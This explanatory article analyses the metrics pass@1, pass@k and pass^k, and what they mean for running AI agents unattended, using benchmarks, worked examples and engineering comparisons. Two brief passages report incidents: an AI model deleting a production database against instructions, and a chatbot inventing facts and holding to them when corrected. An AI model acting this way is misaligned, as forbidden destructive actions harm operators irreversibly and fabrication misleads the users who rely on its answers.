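# How reliably coding and tool-use agents repeat a success, and what that means for running them unattended

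## Repeated runs of one task and three ways to score them

An AI agent is a language model plus a program that gives the model tools and lets it act over many steps. The program, called a harness or scaffold, sends the model its instructions, carries out the tool calls the model writes (such as opening a file or looking up an order), returns the results, and repeats the cycle until the model finishes or reaches a limit. Agents repair software, change flight bookings and process refunds. Unlike most ordinary programs, an agent that completes a task once may fail when it gets exactly the same task again.

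An agent's failure to repeat a success matters more when nobody is checking its work. If a person reviews the result first, a failed attempt usually means some lost time and a second try. In an unattended run, the agent's actions take effect before anyone reviews them, so a refund may already have gone to the wrong customer. Anyone deciding whether to run an agent unattended therefore needs to know how often it repeats its successes. Researchers have three scores that bear on this: pass@1, pass@k and pass^k. All three are calculated from the same records of repeated runs, but for a single agent they can be 65%, nearly 100% and nearly zero, respectively.

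### What makes two runs the same

A run is one complete attempt at a task. Two runs are repeats of each other if the same agent makes both and both start from the same instructions, tools and initial state.

The usual test for coding agents is SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 tasks. Each task gives the agent the code of a public project and an issue from GitHub, which is a report of a fault or a missing feature in that project. The agent reads files, edits them and runs commands until it has a fix, and automated unit tests then check whether the fix works. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of their agents ten times on all 500 tasks, changing nothing between runs. They define an agent as a model paired with a scaffold, so runs of the same model in different scaffolds don't count as repeats. Changing the scaffold can change the results substantially.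 The coding model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks on average in a minimal scaffold and 34.9% in a more elaborate one.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is the customer-service counterpart. In one of its retail tasks, a second language model plays a customer, Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to be told both amounts. The agent has the shop's policy document and tools that read and change the order database. Whatever course the conversation takes, a run succeeds if the database shows exactly one change, the return of the water bottle with the refund going to Mei's credit card, and the agent's messages include the two amounts, 54.04 and 41.64.

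"The same task" means something looser here than in the coding example. The database and Mei's script stay fixed from run to run, but a language model writes her lines anew each time, so the agent gets the same request in different words. Yao and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how much randomness a model uses in choosing its next token, to zero for the agent and one for the customer. At zero, a model always picks the most likely token. Some of the variation in τ-bench results therefore comes from the customer. A deployed agent would face that variation anyway, so it seems right to count it, but a success followed by a failure on τ-bench doesn't necessarily mean that the agent itself behaved randomly.

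The initial state needs more care when the agent changes records. The shop in τ-bench allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. If the agent returns Mei's bottle in one run and nobody restores the database, the task will be impossible in the next run. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) prevent this in their test environment, Thinkingbox, by resetting the database before every attempt and giving each attempt a separate tool session, so that no two attempts share records, cached results or leftover changes.

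Bjarnason and colleagues got different results from identical configurations even at temperature zero, where in theory every run should be the same.

### The three scores

The per-task success rate, p, is the probability that a given agent succeeds on a run of a given task. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) treats p as a fixed and generally unknown number, and each run as a toss of the same coin, which lands heads with probability p.

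The value of p also depends on the checker, the test or program that decides whether a run passes. If the agent files Mei's return without getting her explicit confirmation, it breaks the shop's policy. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that such a run still passes because the final database is correct. So p is how often the agent satisfies the checker, which may be somewhat more often than it does the job properly.

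Given p for every task in a set, the scores are:

```
pass@1 = mean over tasks of p
pass@k = mean over tasks of 1 − (1 − p)^k
pass^k = mean over tasks of p^k
```

Pass@1 is the average success rate on one run. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, which is one minus the chance that all k fail. Pass^k ("pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. The formulas for pass@k and pass^k multiply probabilities, so they hold only if the k runs on a task are independent. This is another reason to keep caches and leftover records from passing between runs. All three scores are equal at k = 1. As k grows, pass@k never falls and pass^k never rises.

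If an agent succeeds 90% of the time on one task and 40% of the time on another, its pass@1 across the two tasks is 65%. Over three runs, the chance of at least one success is 99.9% on the easier task and 78.4% on the harder one, for an average, or pass@3, of 89%. The chance that all three runs succeed is 72.9% on the easier task and 6.4% on the harder one, for an average, or pass^3, of 40%.

A single sweep through a benchmark only estimates pass@1, although many papers report the score from one sweep as pass@1. When Yao and colleagues sampled one run of each of their 115 retail tasks to study the failures, the agent passed 65.2% of them. Its average over repeated runs was 61.2%.

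Pass@k is the older of the two scores with a k in their names. It comes from research on code generation, where a programmer can run k candidate programs through unit tests and keep one that passes. Milletarì and Kundu credit its standard estimator to a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues on language models trained on code. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in June 2024 with *τ-bench*. They reasoned that customer service agents can't discard failed attempts in this way, since an agent gets one chance with each customer and a business may run millions of these conversations. Their best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, averaged 61.2% on retail tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight runs, was under 25%. Newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4o, and the figures are now of historical interest as the first published use of the score.

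### Why the average does not determine pass^k

Repeated runs are needed because raising a published pass@1 to the power k can give the wrong score when success rates differ between tasks. Two hypothetical agents illustrate this. The uniform agent succeeds 65% of the time on every task, while the split agent always succeeds on 65% of the tasks and never on the rest.

| | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 | pass@20 | pass^20 |
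|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform agent | 65% | 99.98% | 3.2% | almost 100% | 0.02% |
| Split agent | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |

The uniform agent's chance of succeeding on every run is multiplied by 0.65 with each additional run, so after twenty runs it is about 0.02%. The split agent's score stays at 65% however many runs are made, because each task has a success rate of either one or zero. Both agents have the same average success rate, but the split agent's pass^20 is more than 3,000 times higher.

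The general fact is an inequality:

```
mean of p^k  ≥  (mean of p)^k
```

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), a paper that models agent runs as Markov chains, proves that for any hidden condition k runs share, the average of p^k is at least the average p raised to the power k. In a benchmark, the shared condition is which task the runs are attempting. The proof uses Jensen's inequality, which applies because the curve p^k bends upward. For k of 2 or more, the two values are equal only when p is the same on every task.

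At k = 2, the gap equals the variance of p, because the mean of p² is the square of the mean plus the variance. For the split agent, that sum is 0.4225 + 0.2275 = 0.65. Variation in success rates between tasks therefore raises pass^k above the naive calculation. It also lowers pass@k below 1 − (1 − mean of p)^k, since extra attempts make no difference on tasks that the agent always solves or never solves.

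Pass^k also has a ceiling. It can never be higher than pass@1, because raising a probability to a power cannot increase it. The average therefore confines pass^k to a range, with the uniform agent at the bottom and the split agent at the top. This range is usually too wide to act on. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* imagines a financial company that ships a refund agent after measuring a pass@1 of 0.72 and also tracks pass^5 on an internal dashboard. From the 0.72 alone, the company could conclude only that pass^5 is between 19% and 72%. For GPT-4o on τ-bench's retail tasks, the range for pass^8 is 2% to 61.2%. The measured value, just under 25%, falls inside it, as measured values generally do.

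The same paper proposes treating a large gap between measured pass^k and the k-th power of pass@1 as a sign that repeated runs are not behaving like independent draws from one fixed process. This is useful for a batch of runs on one task, where a gap might point to a shared cache or a server that was faulty for part of the afternoon. On a benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks, the differences in difficulty would produce a gap every time, even with no fault in the runs.

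Milletarì and Kundu advise calculating pass@k or pass^k for each task, then averaging across tasks. Pooling all the runs into one success rate and applying the formula to that rate generally gives a different result, which is lower for pass^k.

### Two estimates from a limited number of runs

In practice nobody knows p. An evaluator has n runs of a task and c successes among them, and there are two common ways to get from these to pass^k:

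```
unbiased estimate = C(c, k) / C(n, k)
plug-in estimate  = (c / n)^k
```

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The unbiased estimate, which Yao and colleagues published along with the score, is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. It needs at least k runs. The plug-in estimate treats the observed success rate as p and raises it to the power k. Milletarì and Kundu explain the difference as drawing without and with replacement. The unbiased estimate draws k different runs from the n available, while the plug-in estimate puts each run back before the next draw, so it can count one lucky run several times as if it were several separate runs.

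Suppose an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, and k = 8. There are 45 ways to choose eight runs out of ten, and only one of them avoids both failures, so the unbiased estimate is 1/45, or 2.2%. The plug-in estimate is 0.8^8, or 16.8%. The two estimates are far apart, but both are calculated correctly from the same runs.

Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026) use this example in *AgentWorld*, but they interpret the 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row will have a good experience with an agent whose true success rate is 80%. That chance is actually 16.8%. The 2.2% is the unbiased formula's estimate from one batch of ten runs. "Unbiased" means only that the estimates would average out to the right answer if the evaluator repeated the ten-run experiment many times. The table shows this calculation for an agent whose true p is 0.8.

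| Successes in 10 runs | Chance of this result | Unbiased estimate of pass^8 | Plug-in estimate of pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or fewer | 32.2% | 0 | 5.8% or less |
| 8 | 30.2% | 2.2% | 16.8% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 20.0% | 43.0% |
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Average over all results | | 16.8% | 28.7% |

The unbiased estimate averages exactly 16.8%, the true value, but it is zero about a third of the time and 100% about a tenth of the time. The plug-in estimate varies less but is 12 percentage points too high on average. Its bias has the same cause as the inequality above. Since the curve p^k bends upward, a lucky batch raises the estimate by more than an equally unlucky batch lowers it. The two estimates get closer with more runs. For 80 successes in 100 runs, the unbiased estimate is 15.6%, compared with the same plug-in value of 16.8%.

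The two estimates differ most when k equals the number of runs, n. With 19 successes in 20 runs and k = 20, the unbiased estimate is zero because there are too few successes to fill a sample of 20, while the plug-in estimate is 0.95^20, or 36%. In this case, the unbiased estimate for a task is one if every run succeeded and zero otherwise. That makes it almost useless for judging a single task, since 19 out of 20 and 0 out of 20 both score zero. Averaged over several hundred tasks, it becomes the share of tasks on which the agent never failed, and the errors on individual tasks largely cancel.

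The unbiased estimate is therefore better for averaging over a large benchmark and for comparing agents that were run different numbers of times. Averaging plug-in estimates over many tasks does not remove their bias, because the errors go in the same direction on every task where success is uncertain. The plug-in estimate is better for looking at one task, because it distinguishes a near miss from a hopeless case. Both estimates are 100% for a task with a perfect record, but Milletarì and Kundu caution that such a record does not establish that p is one.

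Published figures do not always make clear which estimate was used. Li and colleagues ran each of their 507 tasks 20 times and reported plug-in values of pass^20. We can tell because the 17.60% they list for the model Kimi-K3 would be 89.2 tasks out of 507, and the number of tasks that succeeded in all 20 runs must be a whole number. Reading the 17.60% as the share of tasks that succeeded in all 20 runs would slightly overrate the model.

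The unbiased estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). With 8 successes in 10 runs and k = 8, it is 100%, because any eight of the ten runs include at least six successes. The same ten runs therefore give a success rate of 80%, a pass@8 of 100%, and an estimated 2.2% chance that eight runs all succeed. Agarwal and colleagues chose their example to show this contrast.

### Consistency and reliability

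An agent is consistent on a task if its runs all end the same way, and reliable if they all succeed. An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, and so is the split agent, which fails every run on 35% of its tasks.

A low pass^k can mean that the agent can't do many of the tasks at all, or that it can do most of them but fails on some runs. These problems call for different remedies. If p is zero on a task, the agent has to gain the ability, or the operator has to keep such tasks away from it. If p is 0.6, the agent already has the ability but doesn't use it dependably. The literature tends not to separate ability from consistency. Yao and colleagues present pass^k as a measure of both, and Agarwal and colleagues call it a consistency metric.

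Subtracting pass^k from pass@k isolates inconsistency. For a single task the difference is 1 − (1 − p)^k − p^k, which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and, for k of 2 or more, largest when p is 0.5. At k = 20 the difference is zero for the split agent and nearly 100 percentage points for the uniform agent. Bjarnason and colleagues interpret the gap between the two curves as a measure of how much an agent's results depend on chance. The gap does not measure how often the agent succeeds. It would also be zero for an agent with a pass@20 and a pass^20 of 5%, which solves the same few tasks on every run and fails all the others.

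## The case for requiring success on every run

A programmer testing candidate patches can discard a failed attempt and try again, but an unattended agent can't. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), which proposes a standard format for agent tests, argues that agents in production have to work on the first attempt without supervision, so pass^k is the "mathematically appropriate" metric for them and pass@k is "dangerously misleading".

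This reasoning has a gap. Removing the reviewer and the retry rules out pass@k, but it doesn't justify raising a success rate to a power. That step is justified if the agent will run many times before anyone looks and the operator cares whether every run succeeds. Otherwise, pass@1, the success rate p on the first attempt, is enough.

The same paper illustrates the difference between the two metrics with an agent that scores 97% on pass@3 and about 34% on pass^3. It attributes these figures to empirical testing, but they may be just a worked example, since the formulas give the same results (97.3% and 34.3%) for an agent that succeeds 70% of the time on every task.

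### k as exposure

In the argument for pass^k, k stands for exposure, the number of runs that take place before anyone looks at the results, though on a benchmark it is often just the number of repeats the evaluator had the resources to run. Reliability engineers have long worked with exposure, and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, adopts a definition from their field. It defines reliability as the probability of failure-free operation over a stated number of future tasks, drawn from a particular user's pattern of use. The unit of exposure depends on the system. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, mention miles, task-hours and tool calls, and they refuse to calculate failure rates from incident reports that don't record exposure.

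So k is the number of runs between human checks, which depends on the deployment. It is 30 for a nightly job that someone checks once a month, and 400 for a customer-service agent that handles 400 conversations between reviews.

Pass^k measures how reliably an agent repeats one task, but in the customer-service case the tasks vary from customer to customer. If each request is an independent draw from the same mix, the chance that all k succeed is the average success rate raised to the power k, which is lower than pass^k whenever tasks differ in difficulty. The split agent from the previous section has a pass@1 and a pass^8 of 65%, but only a 3.2% chance of serving eight randomly chosen customers without a failure. A benchmark's pass^k therefore overstates how reliably an agent will handle mixed traffic.

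### Thirty unattended nights

Suppose an agent reconciles a company's invoices every night, and someone reviews the results after 30 nights. Let p be the probability that the agent reconciles the invoices correctly on a given night, and assume the nights are independent.

| p | No failure in 7 nights | No failure in 30 nights | No failure in 365 nights | Average failures in 30 nights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
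| 0.90 | 48% | 4% | under 0.01% | 3 |
| 0.95 | 70% | 21% | under 0.01% | 1.5 |
| 0.99 | 93% | 74% | 3% | 0.3 |
| 0.9983 | 99% | 95% | 54% | 0.05 |

An agent that succeeds on 99% of nights still fails at least once in about one month in four. At 95%, nearly four months in five contain a failure. For a 95% chance of a month without failures, the nightly success rate has to be about 99.83%, or one failure in roughly 585 nights. Dividing the tolerable chance of a bad series by the number of runs gives a close estimate of the acceptable failure rate, in this case 5% divided by 30, or 0.17% per night. Doubling the number of runs halves the failure rate the operator can accept.

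The operator could also review the agent's work more often. With a weekly review, k is 7, and a 95% chance of a clean week requires a p of only 0.9927. But the review doesn't make the agent more reliable, and at that p the chance of a clean month is 80%. A weekly review limits how long a mistake can go unnoticed to a week, which helps if someone can still correct it. If nobody can, k has to count every run in the agent's working life, however often someone reviews them.

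These calculations assume that each night's result is independent of the others. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a framework for testing agents under simulated production faults, warns that this is often untrue of real runs. For the invoice job, the most likely problem is a shared cause, such as a supplier changing its invoice format, which makes the agent fail every night until someone notices. At the same nightly success rate, failures that cluster like this leave more months clean. In the extreme case, an agent that fails every night of one month in twenty, and on no other nights, succeeds on 95% of nights and has a 95% chance of a clean month, compared with 21% in the table. But every run in its bad months fails, so the higher figure is not clearly an improvement.

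### When one failure matters most

Requiring success on every run makes most sense when one failure undermines the other successes. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, imagine an airline's agent that receives the same refund request five times under identical conditions, approves it three times and denies it twice. If the requests come from five customers, the airline has treated people in the same circumstances differently, which could damage its reputation and perhaps lead to a lawsuit. The three approvals don't offset the two denials and, if anything, make them harder to defend. With a success rate of 60%, the chance that all five customers get their refund is 8%. With a rate of 95%, it is 77%.

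Irreversible damage is another reason to require success on every run. In 2025 the AI assistant of Replit, a coding platform, deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. Neither a long record of correct runs nor a second attempt at the task can restore a deleted database. Only a backup can, and the operator has to arrange that separately from the agent. Without a backup, the operator needs every run to avoid such a deletion for as long as the agent can access the database.

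Failures can also build on each other. Microsoft's 2023 preview of its Bing chatbot invented facts and stuck to them when corrected, and over long conversations its persona drifted into hostility or declarations of affection. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations, which reduced k, if k counts replies instead of whole runs.

Mistakes can also carry over from one run to the next. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide for developers, warns that because agents change the state they work in, their mistakes can "propagate and compound". If the invoice agent records a wrong balance on the fourth night, the next 26 nights start from that balance and may all come out wrong, even if the agent makes no other mistake. This hardly affects the chance of a clean month, since every night before the first failure still starts from correct records, but it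 greatly increases how much someone has to repair at the end. Tests that restore the initial state before every run will miss that extra work.

### Who asks for it, and how much they ask

Much of the published support for pass^k is an argument against pass@k. Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, a survey from the software company SAP, write that pass^k better captures what "mission-critical deployments" need, and that "occasional success is insufficient" where auditors expect repeatable behaviour. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), a study of agents that operate ordinary desktop software, also says that one success in several attempts isn't enough. Both points seem right, but neither shows that an operator should prefer pass^k to the average success rate, because neither gives the operator a reason to care whether every run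 in a series succeeds.

Anthropic's guide recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k where consistency is essential, especially for agents that deal with customers. For coding, Anthropic says developers are often most interested in pass@1. The choice thus depends on what users expect from the product, not on whether anyone reviews the work. The guide does recommend a pass rate of nearly 100% on regression tests, which cover tasks an agent already handles and must not get worse at.

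Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton, who found reliability improving more slowly than accuracy, recommend that reliability requirements rise with an agent's autonomy, since nobody catches an unattended agent's mistakes before they take effect. They suggest that an organisation could set minimum levels of consistency and safety that an agent must reach before it moves from a sandboxed pilot to production. They write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest "may be a useful assistant yet an unacceptable autonomous system". In the nightly-job table, an agent with that success rate has a 4% chance of completing a month without a failure.

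They do not ask for success on every run, however. They set no general threshold, and one example they give of a pass criterion for testing agents is "succeeds on at least 95% of runs". Their score for outcome consistency on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate, so an agent that always fails gets full marks. They prefer an agent that succeeds on the same 60% of tasks every time to one that succeeds 60% of the time on every task, because the operator can plan around the first. This is why the word "unpredictably" matters in their remark about the 90% agent. If the operator knew in advance which 10% of tasks the agent would fail, it could do the rest unattended.

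*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) turns the Princeton measures into a procedure. The evaluator sets floors, or minimum acceptable results, before the test runs begin, and reports each measure separately instead of combining them into one score. Setting the floors first prevents the evaluator from choosing ones the agent has already cleared. Pan and colleagues also include the all-of-k rate among their measures of consistency. They count a run as a success only if it leaves the records correct and causes no side effects, a stricter standard than many benchmark checkers apply.

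The contrast between assistant and autonomous system assumes that the reviewer is good at reviewing. *READY or Not* (2026), which presents a method for calculating how much human review a reliability target requires, assumes in its main analysis that cases sent to a person come out right 90% of the time. In its test cases, the agents do worse than that on the cases they keep, so no way of splitting the cases between agent and reviewer can be more than 90% reliable. A process at that level would have the same 4% chance of getting through 30 cases without a failure. The 90% figure is not a measurement of real reviewers, but an operator who demands a month without failures from an agent should check whether the current human process delivers one.

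### The comparison with safety-critical engineering

Rabanser and colleagues draw their idea of reliability from industries where a failure can kill people. Aviation standards require flight-critical software to behave deterministically. Standards for nuclear plants require safety systems to act reproducibly within tight time limits, and regulators model thousands of ways a reactor could fail. In process industries, the standard IEC 61508 sets target failure probabilities according to the consequences of a dangerous failure.

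Some of these targets come from the same reasoning as the nightly-job calculation. The aviation target for a catastrophic failure is less than one in a billion flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains it by starting from a limit of one accident per ten million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. If about 100 different failure conditions could each cause a fatal accident, dividing the limit among them allows each to occur at most once in a billion hours. IEC 61508 uses the probability that a safety system fails when called on, and Zhao explains that engineers can use this to calculate the probability of failure-free operation over the next N demands. If the demands are independent, the result is p^k, where p is the probability of success on each demand and k is N.

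These targets apply to dangerous failures, though, while pass^k counts every failure. Aircraft certification grades failures from minor to catastrophic and requires the worst to be the rarest. Rabanser and colleagues describe two hypothetical file-management agents that both succeed on 80% of tasks. One sometimes misnames a folder, while the other has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive. The two could have identical pass^k scores even though the second agent's failures are much worse. The aviation precedent therefore supports requiring a series of runs with no catastrophic failure, but is compatible with a fair number of small ones. The Princeton group takes a similar approach by keeping safety out of its overall score and treating it as a hard constraint.

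Aircraft designers also plan for parts to fail. *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, stated that a single failure should not prevent continued safe flight and landing, and that designers should usually combine two or more protective techniques. Its 2024 replacement, *System Design and Analysis*, still refers to a no-single-failure requirement. For an agent, the equivalent would be a spending limit, a restorable backup or a block on deletions. An operator with such protections can accept a lower p from the agent, because fewer of its failures do lasting harm. The most important limit on the comparison seems to be that engineers set their strictest targets for what the whole system does to people, while requiring success on every run sets such a target for a single component.

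Researchers also disagree about whether the classical definition of reliability fits agents. The definition requires a clear notion of failure, a known distribution of tasks and fixed operating conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents currently lack all three. An agent can reach a correct result by an unsafe route, it can meet web pages and instructions that nobody foresaw, and the software around it keeps changing. Zhao accepts most of these difficulties but concludes that they call for more careful modelling, not a different definition of reliability. Which position is more convincing depends on the job. For nightly invoices, an operator can say what counts as an error and can sample past invoices to see what a typical night looks like. For a general assistant with a web browser, it is hard to say what p, and therefore p to the 30th power, would refer to.

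Even for a well-defined job, p has to be measured on tasks that reflect what the job involves and how often each kind of task comes up. Zhao recalls a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure, on average, only once in about 5,000 years. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. Benchmark designers often pick tasks because they are difficult, regardless of how common they are in practice. An agent may therefore have a poor pass^k on a benchmark because of tasks that the invoice job never involves, or a good one despite failing on a type of invoice that arrives every week.

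## The case for average success rates and for retries

Requiring success on every run is only one way to judge an unattended agent. An operator could instead estimate how many failures to expect and how much damage they will do, which requires only the average success rate. Or the operator could run the agent several times and keep a result that passes a check, so some inconsistency would be harmless and may even help.

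### Counting failures

If an agent succeeds with probability p on each run, the expected number of failures in k runs is k(1 − p). For mixed traffic, p is the average success rate over the mix. The runs don't have to be independent, because clustering changes when failures happen but not how many happen on average.

At a 95% success rate, the invoice agent from the previous section averages 1.5 failures per 30 nights, whether the nights are independent or all the failures fall in one month out of twenty. An operator who plans around expected failures can therefore ignore hidden conditions that the runs share. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* proves that these conditions raise the all-of-k rate, which is the chance that all k runs succeed.

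If every failure costs about the same and the costs add up, the expected loss is k(1 − p) times the cost of one failure. Suppose each night the agent fails takes $200 of an accountant's time to fix, and reconciling the invoices by hand costs $40 a night. The agent's failures then cost $300 a month on average, while the manual process costs $1,200. The agent is the better choice unless it costs more than $900 a month to run, even though nearly four months in five contain a failure. Raising its success rate from 95% to 99% would save another $240 a month, so that is the most the operator should pay for the improvement. The operator can make both decisions without knowing the chance of a month with no failures.

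Large internet services already work this way. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter on how the company keeps its services running, defines availability as the share of requests that succeed. A service that handles 2.5 million requests a day with a target of 99.99% can fail 250 of them and still meet the target. If failures are independent and occur at that rate, the chance of a day without any is about 1 in 10^109, so a service that Google considers good enough would almost certainly fail an all-of-k standard applied to a day's requests. For a service that earns $1 million and whose requests are all equally valuable, Google would pay at most $900 to improve availability from 99.9% to 99.99%. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* calls 100% "the wrong reliability target for basically everything", with pacemakers and anti-lock brakes as exceptions.

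People would fail an all-of-k standard too. A clerk who handles 99.5% of cases correctly has a 13% chance of getting through 400 cases without a mistake, and a 0.7% chance of getting through 1,000. For any worker who sometimes makes mistakes, the chance of a perfect record approaches zero as k grows.

Scores near zero are also poor for comparing agents. A second clerk who is right 99% of the time has a 0.004% chance of getting 1,000 cases in a row right, which makes the first clerk look about 150 times better, even though the first makes five mistakes on average and the second makes ten. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which proposes measures for agents on long tasks, switches to partial credit when pass^k is near zero. An agent that completes eight of ten subtasks then scores higher than one that completes one. This helps researchers compare agents, but it may mislead an operator, because a half-finished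 change to a database can be worse than no change.

### When the average misleads

The harm from failures is not always proportional to their number. Google points out that a constant low rate of failures and an occasional full outage can produce the same number of errors but affect the business very differently. It also says that engineers should quickly fix a contacts app that sometimes fails to load profile pictures, but that taking the whole service down may be the right response if the app shows one user's private contacts to another.

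The score an operator needs depends on how losses grow with the number of failures. If the first failure does all the damage, perhaps because the client cancels the contract, the expected loss is that damage multiplied by the chance of at least one failure, so the operator needs to know the chance that all k runs succeed. If each failure adds the same loss, the average success rate is enough.

If each additional failure does more harm than the last, neither figure is enough. The company might be able to correct a few wrong nights a month but miss a tax deadline if there are ten or more. An agent that succeeds on 95% of nights, with independent failures, has about a one-in-a-million chance of failing that often in a month. The agent whose failures all fall in one month in twenty has the same average and a much better chance of a clean month, but it will cause a missed deadline in each of its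 bad months. The operator therefore needs to know how failures cluster, which would be unnecessary if the expected-failures argument held.

The average also doesn't show which tasks fail. Milletarì and Kundu give the example of an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% on another. If the harder task makes up three quarters of the work, the average is 35%. If the proportions are reversed, it is 65%, although the agent hasn't changed.

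They also compare a model before and after additional training on the business tasks in Thinkingbox. On the banking tasks, the average success rate rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, but the observed rate fell on 28 of the 104 tasks. Some of those falls were probably due to chance, since only 46 of the 97 changes in either direction were statistically significant. Even so, an operator who switched to the new model for its better average might find that it fails at something the old one could do.

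*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical work, has a more extreme example. It sorts tasks into "go", "divert" and "stop" tiers and gives agents three attempts at each task. On the "divert" tasks, 11 of 13 agents got no task right on all three attempts, and the best agent did so on only 11% of tasks. On the "stop" tasks, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 and pass@3 were equal, which means its three attempts at each task were either all right or all wrong.

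These examples are a good reason to report results by task type, but not to prefer pass^k to the average, because a pass^k averaged over all the tasks would hide the same weakness. The weakness would show up in the worst-task rate, which is the success rate on the type of task where the agent does worst.

### Retrying until a result passes

Bjarnason and colleagues write that randomness in agent runs "has a good aspect", because an operator can benefit from it by trying again. One of their coding agents solved 34.4% of tasks on the first attempt, but 52.9% in at least one of five attempts.

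In the ideal case, a checker accepts every good result and rejects every bad one, the attempts are independent, and a rejected attempt wastes only time and computing power. The operator runs the agent until the checker accepts a result, up to k attempts. The success rate of the whole process is then pass@k.

Retries on these terms can turn a mediocre agent into a dependable process. If an invoice agent that succeeds 90% of the time can make up to three attempts a night, its nightly success rate rises to 99.9%, and its chance of a month without a failed night rises from 4% to 97%. It needs a second attempt on only one night in ten, so it averages 1.11 runs a night. The requirement that every night succeed then applies to the agent and checker together, and the agent alone can fall well short of it.

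Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, calculate the expected cost of a correct result by dividing the cost of one attempt by p, the probability that an attempt succeeds. This works because an agent needs 1/p attempts on average to produce its first correct result, if attempts are independent. An agent that costs $0.20 per attempt and succeeds 40% of the time costs $0.50 per correct result, while one that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 95% of the time costs $1.05. The less reliable agent is cheaper by this measure, but the formula counts only the cost of running the model. If a person also has to spend $2 of working time checking each attempt, the costs rise to $5.50 and $3.16, and the more reliable agent is cheaper.

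With a perfect checker and five attempts, an agent that succeeds 60% of the time on every task reaches 99% on every task, while an agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks stays at 60%. Rabanser and colleagues prefer the second agent, but a perfect checker makes the first one better, so whether inconsistency helps or hurts depends on what the operator can check.

Coding comes closest to the ideal case for retries. If a project has a full test suite, developers can use it to choose which patch to keep, and each failed attempt changes only a copy of the files, which they can delete.

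### What retries require

Even in coding, the tests needed to check a fix may not exist. SWE-Bench-Verified grades fixes with tests taken from the project's own repair of the bug, but a new bug has no such repair yet. The project's existing tests can show whether a patch breaks something else, but not necessarily whether it fixes the bug. If a checker sometimes accepts bad results, each retry adds another chance of accepting one.

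An operator without a checker could let the model judge its own work. Erol and colleagues tested majority voting, which takes the most common of several answers, and self-refinement, in which a model revises its own answer. They found that the gains were small and rarely justified the extra cost. This suggests that most of the value of retries comes from an independent check, though the tests used question-and-answer benchmarks and models from 2024 and early 2025, so the result may not hold for current agents.

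Retries also work only if a failed attempt makes no lasting changes. If the agent returns the wrong item for Mei in τ-bench, the shop's limit of one return per order rules out a second attempt. A benchmark that resets the database before each attempt will still produce a pass@k for this task, but the shop could never achieve that rate because it can't reset a real order.

One way to prevent retries from leaving unwanted changes behind is to check each action before it takes effect. *Think Before You Act* (2026) uses a judge to assess each change an agent proposes to make to records against a set of questions. The judge can send the proposal back to the agent. For the airline tasks in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, 86 questions cover the six tools that can change records. A proposal that is sent back hasn't changed any bookings, so the agent can safely try again, but the method still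 depends on the judge recognising bad proposals.

Retries are also less attractive when each attempt takes hours. Milletarì and Kundu warn that the time and computing power needed may make retries undesirable for long tasks, even if the agent eventually succeeds.

The training experiment described above raised the model's average success rate by between 4 and 15 percentage points in the five business settings, but hardly changed its pass@20. The training mostly helped the model succeed more often on tasks it could already solve occasionally. It would therefore have clearly improved results for a company that ran each task once, but done almost nothing for one that could make 20 attempts and reliably pick out a good one.

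### Tasks that never repeat exactly

An operator might object that tests with identical runs are artificial, because customers word their requests differently, tools fail, and the invoices change every night. The operator might therefore see little reason to care whether an agent can do exactly the same thing eight times.

Identical runs show how much an agent's results vary when the task stays the same. If an agent succeeds with one wording of a request and fails with another, the wording may be the cause, or the agent may have failed by chance. The only way to tell is to run each wording several times. These runs can also show an operator that the problem lies with the agent, in which case making customers fill in a standard form won't solve it.

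Repeating identical runs can't show how an agent handles conditions outside the test. An agent that always processes "cancel my order" correctly but always mishandles "I don't want it any more" will have a perfect pass^k if the test includes only the first request, no matter how many times it is run.

The same limit applies to the precision of a benchmark average. Milletarì and Kundu simulate 20 runs on each of 20 tasks, with an average success rate of 48%. If an evaluator treats the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points. If the evaluator accounts for there being only 20 tasks, it is 7.3 points. More runs would give a more precise success rate on those 20 tasks, but no information about tasks the evaluator left out.

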